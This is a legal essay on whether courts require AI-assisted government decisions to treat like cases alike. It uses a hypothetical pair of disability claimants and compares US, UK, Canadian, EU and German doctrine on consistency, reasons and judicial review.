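# Treating like cases alike as a legal requirement for AI-assisted government decisions

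## AI-assisted decisions and the tests courts apply to them

Government agencies use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to sort applications, summarise files, draft letters and recommend outcomes. A decision is AI-assisted if an official signs it but a model did some of this work. Under administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, officials should give real reasons and avoid arbitrary choices. They should also treat like cases alike, though how far this is required varies by country. Language models make like treatment harder to ensure because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

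Two hypothetical applicants, Adams and Baker, apply to the same office for a disability benefit. Both are 53, both drove delivery vans for twenty years, and both have the same spinal disease. Their doctors report that each can stand for only ten minutes and cannot do heavy lifting. The files differ only in names, addresses and the doctors' wording, none of which is relevant under the benefit rules, so the two are like cases. The agency runs each file through a language model, which recommends approval for Adams and refusal for Baker. An official reads and accepts both recommendations, then signs both letters.

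The example is invented but has a real setting. The US Social Security Administration processes millions of disability claims a year through a complex, multi-step procedure, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits* (2025). State offices make the first decision on each claim, and slides from the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026) stress that every state office applies the same policy. So an agency in this position could not say that Adams and Baker came under different rules.

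### Why the model's answers can differ

A language model generates text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It takes in the agency's instructions and the file, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the step with the longer text. Suppose that after "The medical evidence" the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "supports" and 0.4 to "does", the start of "does not support". Software that draws in proportion to those probabilities will continue with "supports" in about 50 percent of runs on the same file and "does" in about 40 percent. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so one early draw can affect the rest of the recommendation. If the file is clear-cut, the model may put nearly all the probability on one answer, and the draw then hardly matters. Operators can also set the software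 to always take the most likely piece, which reduces the variation between runs but does not always eliminate it.

Legal writing on the subject often describes systems that work differently from language models. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned Note in the Harvard Law Review, contrasts traditional algorithms, which always return the same answer to the same input, with machine-learning models that keep learning during use. An ordinary language model fits neither description. Its internal numbers stay fixed until someone installs a new version, but it can give different answers to the same input on the same day.

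Suppose a model recommends approving Adams's application and refusing Baker's, although the relevant facts are the same. The difference could come from run-to-run variation, where the same model gives different outputs for exactly the same text. If a clerk resubmitted Baker's file unchanged and the model recommended approval, the refusal was a matter of chance. The difference could also come from wording variation, where the output changes when the same facts are phrased or ordered differently. Perhaps Adams's doctor wrote "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" and Baker's wrote "standing tolerance approximately ten minutes", and the model gave weight to the milder phrasing. The third possibility is version variation, where outputs differ because the model, its settings or its instructions have changed. Adams's file might have been processed in March and Baker's in May, after the supplier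 replaced the model or a manager rewrote the instructions.

A lawyer would want to know which of these happened, because it affects how the agency can explain the different results. If the version changed, at least someone chose to change it, perhaps for good reasons. If a doctor's phrasing made the difference, it caused the refusal but is irrelevant under the benefit rules. If the output simply varied from run to run, nothing in Baker's circumstances explains the result. The official who signed the letters saw only two recommendations, and could not tell which of these had happened unless the agency had kept the inputs, outputs and settings.

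### What a reviewing court asks

Suppose Baker goes to court. Judicial review is a court's check on whether a government decision was lawful, as distinct from whether it was the best one. The judge does not decide afresh whether Baker is disabled. If the refusal was unlawful the judge will usually send it back, and the agency may refuse him again on proper grounds. (A real Social Security claimant would first go through reconsideration and a hearing, and the court would then ask whether substantial evidence supported the refusal. The example leaves that route aside to show the general test.)

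The general test in the United States comes from the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act, as published by govinfo, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise ...". In arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation. The nearest British and Canadian equivalents are called rationality and reasonableness review.

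The leading statement of the American test concerns car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had withdrawn a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, on the ground that manufacturers planned to fit nearly all of them with belts that drivers could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, above all because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails if it

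- relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- explained itself in a way that runs counter to the evidence; or
- reached a view too implausible to put down to expertise or an honest difference of opinion.

A court will uphold even a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if it can follow the agency's reasoning. Courts have required some version of reasoned decision-making for over a century, as The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) recounts.

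Under the four factors, Baker should win if his letter states that he can stand all day, because that contradicts the file, whoever or whatever wrote the letter. If the letter instead mentions the ten-minute limit, says that Baker could do seated work, and cites a page of the file in support, it may well pass when read on its own. The problem appears only when someone compares the letter with Adams's approval, and none of the four factors expressly mentions how the agency treated anyone else. *State Farm* does require a reasoned analysis from an agency that changes an established policy, but an agency has not obviously changed a policy when its model produces different results for two similar files.

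The duty to give reasons supports all of this, because Baker can use the reasons to decide what to contest and the judge can test them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes reasons and records as the law's way of coping with expertise: generalist judges cannot redo an agency's technical work, so they require it in a form they can inspect, and often check it more for plausibility than for correctness. This depends on the stated reasons being the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. He had said that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that his own department had looked for someone to make that request. The Court sent the decision back because the law requires "genuine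 justifications for important decisions" and this one seemed "contrived".

An agency must also have its reasons when it makes the decision. Courts generally refuse to accept a justification supplied only after somebody challenges the decision. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred stock while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission denied them the terms that some 6,000 other preferred stockholders were to receive, and said that it was only applying fairness principles already laid down by the courts. The Court found that those principles did not justify the denial. The Commission then defended its order on another ground, its own long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. That might have been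 a good reason, but the Court would not uphold the order on it, because only the Commission had the power to make that judgment and it had not done so when it issued the order.

If the agency's lawyers later discover that Baker's scan was six months older than Adams's, they cannot use that difference to defend the refusal unless someone relied on it when refusing him. An agency may, however, give a fuller account of its original reasoning or take the decision again, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020) confirms. Asking the model months later why it recommended refusal probably would not produce an acceptable account, because the model would generate new text that is no evidence of why the official signed the refusal.

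A court judges all this on the administrative record, meaning the materials the decision-makers considered. Judges seldom look beyond it or question officials about their thinking. *Department of Commerce* allows that only on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Baker's record would clearly include the application, the medical reports and the letter. It is much less clear whether it would include the model's recommendation, the instructions behind it and the version in use, and it would not normally include Adams's file. Caputo would extend the record to documents on the purpose, testing, monitoring and version of each AI system an agency uses.

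### What the model was asked to do

*Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical Social Security model that approves the claims it rates most likely to succeed and sends the least promising to a slower track. The same program would decide some claims and only sort others, and the Note concludes that the legal consequences depend heavily on such details. The legal consequences for Baker also depend heavily on them.

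A model that only screens files might put Baker's in a slow queue. This delays his claim, and he may never find out because no letter records the step. If a model summarises the file but omits the ten-minute limit, and the official reads only the summary, the agency may have failed to consider an important aspect of his claim, even though the doctor's report is in the record. If the model recommends an outcome, the official may have merely agreed without exercising any judgment. If it drafts the reasons, the problem is closer to the one in the census case, because the official may have refused Baker for one reason and signed a fluent letter that gives another. If the model decides alone, the decision is strictly no longer AI-assisted, and the agency must show that the law lets it delegate the choice at all.

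Whether an AI system recommends or decides depends on how much attention the official can give. That attention may be shrinking, according to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department cited in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

Federal policy nonetheless relies heavily on this distinction. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, those in which AI is the "principal basis" for an outcome. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler,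 a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said that whether AI is the principal basis "can be really hard to tell" and that it is much easier to ask whether AI forms part of the process at all. Her concern is reasonable, because Baker's agency could say that the official's judgment was the basis for his refusal, and formally it would be right.

### How much agencies use AI

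OMB's latest inventory of federal AI uses, which covers 2025 and was last updated on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 445 of these are classed as high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. GovExec reports growth of 105% over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%; the two start from different totals for 2024. About half of the uses, 1,818, are in operation or on trial, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

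These figures are a rough guide to the number of AI-assisted decisions. They include nuclear reactor controls and space science, and exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also miss much everyday use, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list each use of an off-the-shelf commercial product unless it is high-impact. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If an official pasted Baker's file into one of these chatbots for a quick summary, the inventory might not show it.

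Some named systems come close to the example. The Social Security Administration is improving its Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation tool in an effort to speed up disability decisions as medical records grow more complex, according to *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a page from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) highlights an office at the Department of Health and Human Services that hired the software company Palantir to scan grant applications for conflict with the administration's policies. A dispute over humanities grants has already brought AI's role in this kind of screening before a court.

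Outsiders can learn little about how any of these work. Sanders and Schneier found that the inventory usually describes a use in one sentence, and Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

### The question in dispute

Could the difference between the model's two answers make Baker's refusal unlawful, and what would the agency need to have kept to defend it? Dooling and Ascher, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, leave open whether agencies' use of AI is an ordinary matter for administrative law or a source of arbitrary decisions. There are four competing views on the narrower question of inconsistent outputs.

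One view is that courts should judge only the decision and its stated reasons, so a sound letter to Baker settles the matter regardless of how the official produced it. Another is that an agency that relies on a model must justify doing so by being able to show that the tool was fit for the job. A third is that models should be compared with human officials, who also decide similar cases differently, and that a model's variation should count against an agency only where it is worse than theirs. The last is that judges working case by case cannot settle this, so legislation must limit what agencies may use models for and specify what they must disclose.

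## How far the law requires like cases to be treated alike

American appeals courts consider how an agency treated other people as part of arbitrary-and-capricious review, although the factors in *State Farm* don't include this. An agency that treats like cases differently must give an adequate reason. If it gives none, a court may set the decision aside for unexplained inconsistency. Canadian judges ask for a similar explanation when an agency departs from its established practice. British judges treat consistency as one aspect of rationality, while EU and German law start from a general principle of equality. In all these systems, a good enough reason makes different treatment lawful, so most disputes are about whether two cases are alike and what counts as a good reason.

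### The American rule

In *Westar Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that an agency that makes an exception must make it again in a similar case or "point to a relevant distinction between the two cases". The commission charges electricity companies an annual fee based on how much power they transmit, and companies had until the end of 2002 to correct their figures for 2001. Kansas City Power and Light, which the commission was auditing, sent its correction two months late, and the commission accepted it. Westar then checked its own figures, found similar mistakes and sent its correction almost a year late, but the commission refused it.

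Most of the regulator's reasons were about the value of deadlines and would have justified refusing every late correction. But they applied equally to both companies, so they could not explain why the regulator accepted only one company's correction. The regulator did offer one real distinction, that its auditors had delayed the first company's filing, but the judges found no evidence of this. At the hearing, the regulator's lawyers added that bills had not yet gone out when the first correction arrived. The judges rejected this argument because it was raised too late, and remarked that it also weakened the regulator's case for a strict deadline.

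In *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit made the comparison in two steps. Grayscale ran a fund that held bitcoin, and a stock exchange wanted to list its shares. The Commission had recently approved two funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. But it refused to allow the Grayscale listing, finding that the proposal did not do enough to prevent fraud and manipulation.

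The judges first asked whether the funds were similar "across the relevant regulatory factors". The Commission was concerned about fraud, so the key factor was whether anyone would notice manipulation. Grayscale showed that bitcoin prices and futures prices were 99.9 percent correlated, and that the exchanges had identical agreements to share surveillance information with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures trade. The funds were alike for this purpose, although one held bitcoin and the others held futures contracts.

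The judges then asked whether the Commission had explained the different results. It had called evidence on whether futures prices lead or follow bitcoin prices "unnecessary" for the futures funds, then "central" to Grayscale's application. It also feared that a fund with $30 billion in assets would dominate a futures market with $1.7 billion in open contracts. But Grayscale owned no futures and only 3.4 percent of all bitcoin, and the Commission never explained how the fund would move futures prices. The judges set the refusal aside without ordering approval. The Commission approved Grayscale's fund and several like it in January 2024.

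Both companies had a good comparator, meaning another case that a claimant points to as alike but treated differently. In *M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Fifth Circuit held that an agency cannot ignore a comparator just because every case has its own facts, since it could then let off its friends and punish its enemies without any check. The department had fined a Texas cancer centre $4,348,000 after it lost an unencrypted laptop and two memory sticks with data on about 35,000 people. The centre pointed out that the department had imposed no penalty when a Cedars-Sinai employee lost an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients. The department's administrative judge replied that nothing in the regulations required him to compare penalties. The holding on comparators was one of four independent grounds for the decision, so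 the centre would have won without it.

A court can also reject an agency's stated reason because the agency applies it only some of the time. In the Fifth Circuit's *Noranda Alumina, L.L.C. v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (2016), a refinery had paid a safety penalty that it meant to contest. The manager who handled such matters had quit on the day the notice arrived, and his colleagues mistook the notice for a bill. The Commission refused to reopen the case, reasoning that a company with unreliable internal procedures has no excuse. Yet it reopened several other cases, before and after this one, in which companies had made similar mistakes, including one where the safety manager was away on Christmas vacation. The court concluded that the Commission cited unreliable procedures when it chose to refuse relief, but that they did not explain the refusal. An AI model that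 drafts an agency's letters could easily produce the same pattern by stating a firm rule in one letter and omitting it from the next.

Courts have also applied the rule to benefits. In *Kirk v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2021), the Fourth Circuit quoted the D.C. Circuit's statement of the norm in *Westar*. The Social Security Administration had reopened the claims of people whose lawyer had submitted suspect medical reports, and had excluded those reports without letting the claimants answer the allegation of fraud. The court found this difference in treatment arbitrary because the agency let other beneficiaries in a similar position answer such allegations. In *American Whitewater v. FERC*, a federal appeals court again set aside the energy regulator's orders because the regulator had applied its own precedent inconsistently without a reasoned explanation.

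### Limits of the American rule

Agencies have more freedom when they choose a punishment. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973), an Arkansas stockyard had repeatedly recorded animals at less than their true weight and so underpaid their owners. After several warnings, the Agriculture Department suspended its registration for 20 days. An appeals court cancelled the suspension because it believed the department normally suspended registrations only for intentional and flagrant violations. The Supreme Court restored the suspension. It held that the statute did not require uniform sanctions, and that a sanction within the agency's power is not invalid merely because it is harsher than those in other cases. Justice Stewart dissented, complaining that the majority had ignored the principle that like cases are to be treated alike.

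Their facts help reconcile *M.D. Anderson* and *Butz*, which the judges in *M.D. Anderson* did not mention. In *Butz*, the Agriculture Department was severe because the stockyard had ignored its warnings, and it had suspended other stockyards without finding that they acted intentionally. In *M.D. Anderson*, the health department gave no reason for its severity and refused to compare the case with others. On this reading, *Butz* allows unequal sanctions but does not excuse an agency from answering a claimant who points to a closely similar case. *Butz* also rests on the wide discretion that Congress gave the Agriculture Department to choose remedies, and an official deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit usually has much less discretion.

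A comparator may also carry little weight if it is not a precedent. The orders in *Westar* and *Grayscale* came from the commissioners who ran the agencies, whereas most benefit decisions are unpublished and made by junior officials. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency need not follow staff decisions that were never appealed to its commissioners. *The Limits of Intra-Agency Precedent in Arbitrary-and-Capricious Review* (2023) accordingly separates the duty to treat similar parties similarly from the question of when an earlier order counts as precedent. Social Security's rules make its published rulings binding on staff, but not its ordinary decisions on individual claims. Adams's approval would therefore be a weak precedent. It might still be a usable comparator, because the Fifth Circuit relied on the Cedars-Sinai case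 without asking whether it was precedent, even though that case was only an investigation that ended with no penalty.

Agencies may also change their policies. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court let the broadcasting regulator treat isolated swear words as indecent after years of tolerating them. An agency that changes a policy must show that it is aware of the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

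The Supreme Court applied this rule again in 2025, in a case about the Food and Drug Administration's refusal of applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. The Fifth Circuit had found that the agency changed its requirements without admitting it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*. Under the test described in Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a court first asks whether the agency changed course and, only if it did, whether it gave a satisfactory reason. According to the National Law Review, the Fifth Circuit went wrong at the first step by reading ambiguous and heavily qualified guidance as a settled position. The Court also held that merely expecting an agency to keep enforcing a rule leniently is not serious reliance, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds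 FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) notes.

An agency that deliberately rewrites a model's instructions can defend the stricter decisions that follow. But if the supplier updated the model and refusals rose without anyone noticing, the agency could hardly show that it knew of the change. Even then, the claimant would first have to prove that the agency had a settled position before the update, which the 2025 decision makes harder.

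Finally, a claimant could rely on the U.S. Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she granted it a 33-foot strip for access, though it asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one", meaning someone whom officials intentionally and without a rational reason treat differently from others in the same position.

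In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court limited class-of-one claims by holding that public employees cannot bring them. A jury had found that an Oregon laboratory specialist lost her job for arbitrary and malicious reasons. The Court explained that *Olech* had involved a clear standard, 15 feet, so anyone could measure a departure from it. When decisions rest on subjective judgments about individuals, however, some unequal treatment is an accepted result of giving officials discretion. The Court's example is a traffic officer who tickets only one of many speeding drivers, even for no reason that anyone could state. That driver has no equal protection claim unless the officer chose by race, sex or something similar. Disability decisions fall between these two kinds of case because their criteria are detailed but still call for judgment. A class-of-one claim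 would be difficult there anyway, because an official who never saw the other person's file did not intentionally treat the two people differently.

### The United Kingdom

The leading British case, *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), arose from alleged price-fixing in the tobacco market. According to Carter and Whittle's *Public and regulatory*, the Office of Fair Trading accused 12 companies in 2008, and several admitted wrongdoing in return for lower penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if other companies appealed and won, and the Office assured TM Retail that it would share the benefit. Six companies appealed successfully, and the Office repaid TM Retail's penalty with interest. Gallaher and Somerfield had made the same kind of agreement but received no such assurance, and the Office refused when they also asked for their money back.

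The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the refusal was lawful. Lord Carnwath wrote that domestic law "does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law". Consistency is generally desirable, but a court should ask only whether the difference in treatment was irrational. The difference here was not irrational, because the assurance had been a mistake, TM Retail had relied on it, and repeating the mistake for everyone would have cost public money. Gallaher and Somerfield had known that others might appeal and had taken the risk. The Office's earlier commitments to equal treatment may have given them a legitimate expectation, meaning one that courts will protect because it is based on an agency's promises or practice. The UKSC Blog's *R (Gallagher Group Ltd & Ors) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) notes that even this would not have entitled them to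 a refund of penalties they had accepted.

The same court had used broader language in *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015). A student from India who wanted to extend his visa had to show that he had held £5,400 for 28 consecutive days, but his bank statement covered only 22. An internal instruction told caseworkers to ask for missing documents in such cases, but the official refused the application without asking. The student had never heard of the instruction, so he could hardly have expected officials to follow it. The court still held the refusal unlawful, and Lord Wilson relied on what he called a "free-standing" principle that public bodies should deal consistently with the public.

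*Mandalia* and *Gallaher* are compatible if *Mandalia* applies when an agency fails to follow its own policy and *Gallaher* applies when a claimant can only point to someone else who was treated better. On that reading, Baker would have a stronger case in Britain if he could show that the official ignored an instruction than if he could show only that Adams succeeded.

Academic lawyers disagree about whether *Gallaher* was right. Mark Elliott, a public lawyer at Cambridge, criticises it in *Consistency as a free-standing principle of administrative law?* (Public Law for Everyone). Lord Carnwath worried that a general principle of equality would draw judges into policy, because they would have to decide which reasons justify different treatment. Elliott replies that Lord Carnwath made that kind of decision himself, and quite confidently, when he found the Office's treatment of the companies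 justified. Lord Sumption objected to multiplying legal categories without need, but Elliott sees a greater danger in a vague test of rationality that lets judges follow instinct. He points out that courts recognise legitimate expectation as a separate doctrine with detailed rules, even though it also depends on rationality and proportionality. If they recognised consistency in the same way, they could develop rules on when a practice is settled enough for a departure to need justifying.

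In *"Unfairness" in Administrative Law* (Administrative Law Matters), Paul Daly agrees with both the principles and the outcome in *Gallaher*. He quotes Lord Sumption's remark that if people must be treated equally unless there is a reason not to, it is still an open question what counts as a valid reason. That is true, but the rationality test leaves the same question open. Either way, the agency needs a reason for the difference, so making equal treatment a separate ground of review would probably change the result only where judges now apply the rationality test very loosely. A more basic problem for a British claimant may be that the common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although statutes and procedural fairness often require them.

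### Canada

In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada restated the law of judicial review and explained how reasonableness review works, including what an agency must do when it departs from past decisions. An official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies. The official read the statute as denying citizenship by birth to children of foreign government employees, and the Court found that reading unreasonable. The outcome did not depend on inconsistency between decisions.

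Earlier decisions do not bind an agency as precedents bind a court. In *Domtar Inc. v. Quebec* (1993), the Court refused to intervene merely because two tribunals had read the same provision on injured workers differently. *Vavilov* keeps this rule but adds that people may expect like cases generally to be treated alike and outcomes not to depend merely on who decides. An agency that departs from a longstanding practice or established internal authority must explain the departure in its reasons, or its decision is unreasonable. The Court also said that an agency whose decisions keep conflicting will find it increasingly hard to justify decisions that merely prolong the conflict.

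So a Canadian claimant need not show that inconsistency is a separate ground, but must identify an established practice. One approval of a similar applicant probably would not be enough. The Court encouraged agencies to promote consistency through training, checklists and templates, as long as officials can still exercise their own judgment. An agency could describe a model's instructions as such a template, but a model, unlike a template, can produce different answers to the same file.

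### The European Union and Germany

Lord Carnwath left European law out of his statement in *Gallaher*, because equal treatment is a general principle of EU law. It binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. They must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. In *Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine* (2008), steelmakers complained that the EU's carbon market covered them but not the chemical and aluminium industries. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable, since all emit greenhouse gases. It still accepted the difference in treatment for the market's first phase, because including the many thousands of chemical plants would have made the new system hard to run, and the aluminium industry emitted far less than the steel industry.

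If two situations are comparable, the EU institution has to justify treating them differently by objective criteria, which helps the claimant. Guidelines also strengthen the claimant's position. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court held that the European Commission may not depart from its published guidelines on fines in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. However, a person cannot rely on an unlawful benefit that somebody else received, as the Court repeated in *The Rank Group* (2011).

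German law can bind an agency to its own regular practice under a doctrine called *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung*, or self-binding of the administration. The doctrine comes from Article 3(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, under which all persons are equal before the law. Suppose a statute allows but does not require a city to give grants to youth clubs. If the city has regularly paid €2,000 to every club with more than 50 members, it must pay the next such club too, unless it has an objective reason to refuse. Internal guidelines do not normally give outsiders rights, but they gain legal effect in this way once the agency regularly follows them.

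The city may change the practice for future cases if it has objective reasons and applies the new practice to everybody. As in EU law, nobody can demand that an agency repeat an unlawful decision. The doctrine matters only where the agency has discretion. If a statute specifies who must receive a benefit, a claimant relies on the statute and gains little from comparing himself with others.

German courts also accept late reasons more readily than American courts do. An agency may supply missing reasons until the end of the last court hearing on the facts, and during the case it may add to its reasons for how it used its discretion. The energy regulator's lawyers in *Westar* might have had a better chance in Germany, although they would still have needed evidence.

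### The rules compared

| | Is inconsistency a ground in itself? | Who must explain it? | What counts as a good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In effect yes, as a form of arbitrariness | The agency, once the claimant shows a close comparator | A relevant distinction that the agency relied on at the time, or an acknowledged change of policy |
| United Kingdom | No, under *Gallaher*; an agency that ignores its own policy is in a weaker position | The agency, if the difference looks irrational | Any rational reason, including a refusal to repeat a mistake |
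| Canada | No, but an unexplained departure from established practice is unreasonable | The agency, in its reasons | A justification that fits the law and the facts |
| European Union | Yes, as a breach of equal treatment | The institution or member state, once the situations are comparable | An objective justification; nobody can claim a repeat of an unlawful benefit |
| Germany | Yes, under Article 3(1), mainly where an agency has discretion | The agency, once a settled practice exists | An objective reason, or a new practice that applies to everyone |

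### Differences that nobody chose

In *Westar*, *Grayscale* and *Gallaher*, someone at the agency knew about both cases and decided to treat them differently, and the judges examined the reason. When the difference comes from run-to-run variation, the agency may have had no reason that judges could examine. The official who refuses Baker may not know that Adams exists, and the only cause of the difference may be that the software randomly picked a different word.

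These rules also apply to unintended differences in treatment. American courts ask for an adequate explanation, and in *M.D. Anderson* the health department lost on this point even though nobody showed why it had spared Cedars-Sinai. German law is clearer. Its constitutional ban on arbitrary treatment is objective, so a court can find a decision arbitrary without finding that any official meant it to be. The Canadian statement that outcomes should not depend merely on who decides also covers unplanned differences.

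Other parts of the law fit AI-assisted decisions badly. A class-of-one claim requires intentional different treatment. *Selbstbindung* and the Canadian duty to explain both require an established practice, and a model that gives varying answers to similar files may never produce one. These two rules could therefore have the odd result of putting an agency with erratic software in a stronger position than one with consistent software. A German claimant could still rely on the ban on arbitrary treatment, and a Canadian claimant could argue that the reasons are inadequate in themselves.

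*Engquist* is the best argument agencies have that the law lets them treat people differently without a reason. But the Court's example was a traffic officer, who must single out some speeding drivers because he cannot stop them all, and a disability office does not have to refuse anyone who qualifies. The Court was also protecting officials' judgment. A model's random draw involves no judgment, although an official who reads the file carefully and then agrees with the model may supply some.

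An agency that approved Adams and refused Baker could also, in several countries, defend the refusal by saying that Adams's approval was a mistake. That defense works if Adams did not qualify. In a borderline case, an official could lawfully have approved or refused either application, so neither result is a mistake and the agency needs another reason. In *Grayscale*, the D.C. Circuit required a distinction to be relevant to the decision and rationally explained. A random draw explains why the results differed, but it is not a distinction between Adams and Baker.

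## The view that courts should judge only the decision and its stated reasons

People who hold this view think a judge reviewing Baker's refusal should read the refusal letter against the record and check that the reasons are lawful, fit the evidence and support the result. The refusal stands if the reasons meet these tests and is set aside if they don't. The court doesn't need to know what software the agency ran or why a model recommended refusing Baker.

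Jones and Ünel give an American version of this view in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act*, which is about agencies that use AI to write regulations. They argue that nothing in the Act stops an agency from using software to gather material, summarise it or even recommend a policy. Agencies already set standards using computer models, and often hire contractors to read and summarise public comments. The Act requires a final rule that is based on evidence, responds to significant comments and is coherently explained. If a rule meets these requirements on its face, a court is unlikely to examine how the agency used AI, "perhaps absent some external reason to suspect overreliance". A rule will fail review if the agency ignored key evidence, whether or not it used AI.

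This is a hedged prediction about what courts will do. Jones and Ünel add that a judge who already distrusts an agency's explanation may rule against the agency after learning that AI helped write the explanation, and they want agencies to disclose their use of AI.

One can go further than predicting that courts will ignore the model and argue that they should. The law entitles Baker to a lawful decision with genuine reasons, but it has never entitled him to have that decision prepared in a particular way. Officials have always relied on summaries, templates and drafts by junior staff. If judges examined the software, they would need expert evidence in cases that now depend on a letter and a file, and they would still have to decide whether the refusal was sound. If a judge set aside a sound refusal because of how it was produced, the case would go back to an official who could lawfully refuse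 again immediately.

### The rules behind the view

American courts presume that officials have carried out their duties properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this presumption in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), when the government tried to undo its own wartime sale of seized German patents. A court would therefore start by assuming that the official who signed Baker's letter had considered his file, and Baker would have to show otherwise.

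The law requires an official to consider the evidence before deciding, but normally forbids anyone to question him about whether he did, which makes a failure hard to prove. Both rules come from a long dispute over the Secretary of Agriculture's cap on the fees that livestock brokers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence, although subordinates may sift and analyse it first. The brokers later questioned the Secretary under oath about how closely he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Court said that he should not have had to answer, because nobody may examine a judge about how he reached a judgment and officials deserve the same respect.

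The exception for bad faith or improper behaviour, which helped the challengers in the census case, comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). An official who simply trusts a tool his agency gave him is not acting in bad faith. Signing a refusal without opening the file might count as improper behaviour, but a claimant would need evidence of it before he could question the official about it.

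### *Haghshenas* and the Chinook software

In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a judge of Canada's Federal Court applied this view directly to software. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a business installing and servicing elevators and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022. The officer wrote that the business plan's revenue projections were speculative because it forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. The plan also budgeted for an office but no warehouse and set the engineer's salary below the provincial average, according to the notes, and there was no evidence that the company had registered as a licensed contractor. The officer was not satisfied that the business would significantly benefit Canada or that Haghshenas would leave when his permit expired.

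Haghshenas argued that the decision came from artificial intelligence, specifically Chinook, a program immigration officers use to process applications. He questioned the program's reliability and said no decision made with it could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

Justice Henry Brown rejected this argument. The evidence was that an officer had made the decision, although the judge accepted that AI had assembled the input for it. A court looks at the record and the decision, and the use of AI does not affect whether it upholds the decision. Any other approach, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". He presumed that the officer had considered all the evidence. He found the doubts about the profits reasonable and dismissed the case.

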